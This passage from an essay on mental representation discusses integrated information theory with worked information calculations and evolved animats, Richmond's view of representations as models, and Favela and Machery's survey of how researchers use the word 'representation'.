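*Integrated information theory*, a theory of consciousness, is instead about information that a system has regardless of its surroundings. Larissa Albantakis explains in *A Tale of Two Animats* that a part of a system has this intrinsic information if its present state limits which states the system could have been in a moment ago and which it could be in a moment later.

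Let m be the present state of the part, and z the state of the whole system. The *cause information* compares the probabilities of the system's earlier states, given m, with what they would be if all earlier states were equally likely. The *effect information* does the same for later states, and in that case the baseline comes from giving each part of the system random inputs:

ci(m) = D( p(z before | m), p(z before) )

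ei(m) = D( p(z after | m), p(z after) )

D measures how different two sets of probabilities are. Albantakis doesn't specify a formula for it here, but a common choice is relative entropy, the average of log₂ of the new probability divided by the old one, weighted by the new probabilities. For our device, each of the four combinations of inputs has a baseline probability of 1/4:

| Output | Inputs it could have come from | Cause information |
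|---|---|---|
| 5 V | Only 5 V and 5 V | log₂(1 ÷ 1/4) = 2 bits |
| 0 V | The other three, with a probability of 1/3 each | log₂(1/3 ÷ 1/4) ≈ 0.42 bits |

The effect information depends on what the output connects to. If the output sets the voltage of another part that copies it, that part goes from being equally likely to be at 0 or 5 volts to being certain to match the output, so the effect information is 1 bit. If the output wire leads nowhere, the effect information is zero.

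The calculation doesn't require us to decide which voltage means "true", so the results hold for any observer. For the same reason, we can't use them to determine whether the device computes AND or OR, or whether its inputs have anything to do with keys. Averaged over the four equally likely inputs, the cause information is about 0.81 bits, which is the mutual information between the inputs and the output. The theory adds the requirement that we set the inputs to every possible state ourselves, so the result reflects causes and not mere correlations.

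### Two simulated agents

Many things besides brains constrain their own past and future, so the theory also counts something as a system only if its parts constrain one another. If part A affects part B but B has no effect on A, cutting the connection from A to B separates them and leaves A's behavior unchanged. They can't be separated this way if B also affects A. Φ (phi) measures how much intrinsic information is lost when we divide the system in the way that loses the least. A network in which signals only pass forward has a Φ of zero.

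Albantakis illustrates this with simple agents that evolved in a computer simulation. Blocks fall one at a time, drifting left or right, and an agent has to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Each agent can have up to two sensors, two motors and four hidden units. The simulation started with 50 separate populations of agents whose units had no connections. In each generation, agents that handled more blocks correctly had more offspring, with random mutations. After 60,000 generations, 13 populations had produced agents that never made a mistake.

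*A Tale of Two Animats* compares two of these perfect agents. In one, signals pass only forward from the sensors to the motors. In the other, two hidden units also affect each other. An observer could describe both agents as trying to catch the small blocks. But according to the theory, the first is a series of switches that an observer has chosen to treat as one thing, and only the second contains a system with boundaries of its own. Those boundaries enclose just the two hidden units.

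This gives a definite answer about which part or whole is the system, but it doesn't explain availability very well. The forward-only agent uses information about block size as successfully as the other agent, and selection preserved its connections for the same reason, so by the definition based on functions, the information is available to both. The integrated part of the other agent excludes the sensors and motors. Albantakis thinks that its two units could at best distinguish something like "this way, not that way", or "same" from "different", which is much less specific than "a small block is falling".

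She also says that the system does not "have" its intrinsic information. A system is in only one state at a time, so it can't compare that state with all the others it might have been in, as the calculation does. A neuron that fires whenever someone sees a picture of the actress Jennifer Aniston receives only electrical signals from other neurons, and none of those signals contains the meaning "Jennifer Aniston". Albantakis concludes that meaning has to come from what a system *is*, not from anything it knows about itself. Even if she is right, this kind of information can exist without anything taking it up, and internal availability was supposed to be about uptake.

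Integration gave no clear advantage in this task, since only 6 of the 13 perfect populations evolved connections that run in both directions. But agents evolved more integrated networks in a harder task, where they had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5. This suggests that integration helps when a task requires more memory, although an engineer could in principle build a large enough forward-only network to do the same job.

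### Doing without a definition

Perhaps we don't need to know what a representation is. In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond argues that philosophers move too quickly from the fact that neuroscientists use representations to explain things to the question of what property all representations share. He thinks we should ask instead how talking about representations helps scientists explain things.

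He answers that it lets them use the structure of something familiar to model something they don't yet understand. Suppose you found an unfamiliar computer on a beach. You might guess that some of its voltages stand for 1s and 0s, and then use what you know about logic to predict what the circuits will do. For our device, you could use either labelling. You would probably pick the one that made the rest of the machine easier to understand, and there would be no further question about which was correct.

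Historians of science similarly used astronomy to work out how the gears behave in the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that calculates the positions of the sun and moon. They could do this because they treated a pin and slot inside it as representing a variation in the moon's motion. In the same way, neuroscientists use the relation between a mouse's outward path and its shortest way home as a model of what the mouse's brain does. Richmond says that in such explanations the environment models the brain, which is the reverse of how we usually think of it.

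He treats misrepresentation as a kind of simplification. Mineralogists call a crystal imperfect if it departs from the ideal structure in their theory. Likewise, when a brain area that normally responds to faces responds to an electrical outlet, scientists can call the response an error and leave it out of their main model. They can include it if they want to understand such errors.

A model still has to predict what the brain does, so some interpretations are better than others. For example, the activity of certain cells in a mouse's brain matches both where the mouse is and which way it is about to turn. It matches the coming turn only because mice tend to move beforehand to the side they will turn to, so location makes the better model. Richmond also doesn't deny that the cells and their activity exist. Ecologists can explain a fall in fish numbers by a loss of trees, even if nobody can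 say exactly what makes something a fish or a tree.

Richmond's account explains a lot of scientific practice, and it removes the puzzle about AND and OR for anyone who is just trying to understand a machine. But he says it would be hopeless as a theory of what representations are. If a thing represented whatever could serve as a good model of it, everyone's hippocampus (a brain area involved in navigation and memory) would represent everyone else's.

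### What researchers mean by the word

A survey provides some evidence that scientists do manage without a definition. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, sent 14,338 emails to researchers and also advertised on blogs, mailing lists and social media. The survey was completed by 736 people. Favela and Machery excluded some of them, such as those who couldn't say what the survey had been about, and then analysed the answers of neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers.

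The participants read about imaginary experiments in which part of someone's brain responded to pictures, mostly of faces. They then rated six descriptions on a seven-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The descriptions were that the activity represented the pictures, was about them, identified them, carried information about them, responded to them or processed them. There were four studies:

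| What the study tested | What the participants read | Result for "represents" |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | The response came from one neuron, or from a whole area | Little difference |
| Specificity | The area responded only to faces, or also to houses | Psychologists agreed more when it responded only to faces; no clear effect for neuroscientists |
| Use | The response just correlated with faces, or the area also belonged to a larger network for recognising them | No clear effect |
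| Error | An area that responds to faces responded once to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to deny that it misrepresented the house |

A large majority in all three groups said that cognition involves representations. But when neuroscientists and psychologists had to apply the word to a particular case, their average answer was "neither agree nor disagree". Most answers were near the middle, so the average wasn't the result of strong agreement and strong disagreement cancelling out. They were much more willing to say that the brain responded to a picture, processed it or carried information about it. Favela and Machery conclude that the scientific concept of representation is imprecise, and suggest that scientists could either make it more precise or stop using it.

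The study of use is the most relevant because it tested something close to internal availability. If researchers generally thought that a state represents only what the rest of the system can use, evidence of a larger network should have made them more willing to say "represents". But Baker points out in *Commentary on Favela and Machery* that the study tested only whether the area contributes to a larger process, not whether it has a function because of evolution or learning. Participants may also have assumed that any brain area belongs to some network, even if the description didn't mention one.

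The uncertain answers may also have more than one explanation. Someone with a very precise concept might choose the middle of the scale because a short description left out details they needed. In the discussion with Middlebrooks, Cao suggests that researchers in different fields may reasonably use the word "representation" in different ways, and Favela compares it to "gene", a loosely defined word that may help different kinds of biologists talk to each other. A survey of how scientists use a word can't establish whether the walker's memory differs from the rings of a tree.

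### Questions about minds

The answers to questions about minds don't seem to depend on our purposes, as the choice of a model can. Suppose the walker develops dementia and can no longer remember the way home. Neurologists might model the damage in several ways and choose the most useful one, but their choice wouldn't affect whether the walker still remembered the route. The neuroscientist John Krakauer makes a similar point in the discussion with Middlebrooks, saying that a week on a neurology ward would convince anyone that mental representations are real, because patients can lose them.

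Egan says that we attribute content for practical purposes even when we talk about whole people. She could accept that the walker has lost an ability, since that is a causal fact, and add that "no longer remembers the route" is a useful way to describe it. But a purpose is also about something. If a neurologist's goal of explaining dementia had content only because attributing it suited someone else's purposes, we would need to explain the content of those purposes too. So at least some people must be in states that are about something whether or not anyone finds it useful to say so.

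This argument doesn't extend to everything that neuroscientists call a representation. Krakauer thinks neuroscientists should stop using the word for activity that merely carries information. Cao would let them keep it, but warns against assuming that these neural representations are the same as the ones a person has, or that finding them explains the person's. An account of the person's representations also has to explain error without relying on a scientist's choice of model. If the city has moved the footbridge, the walker is wrong to expect it after the church, even if no scientist tries to explain the mistake.
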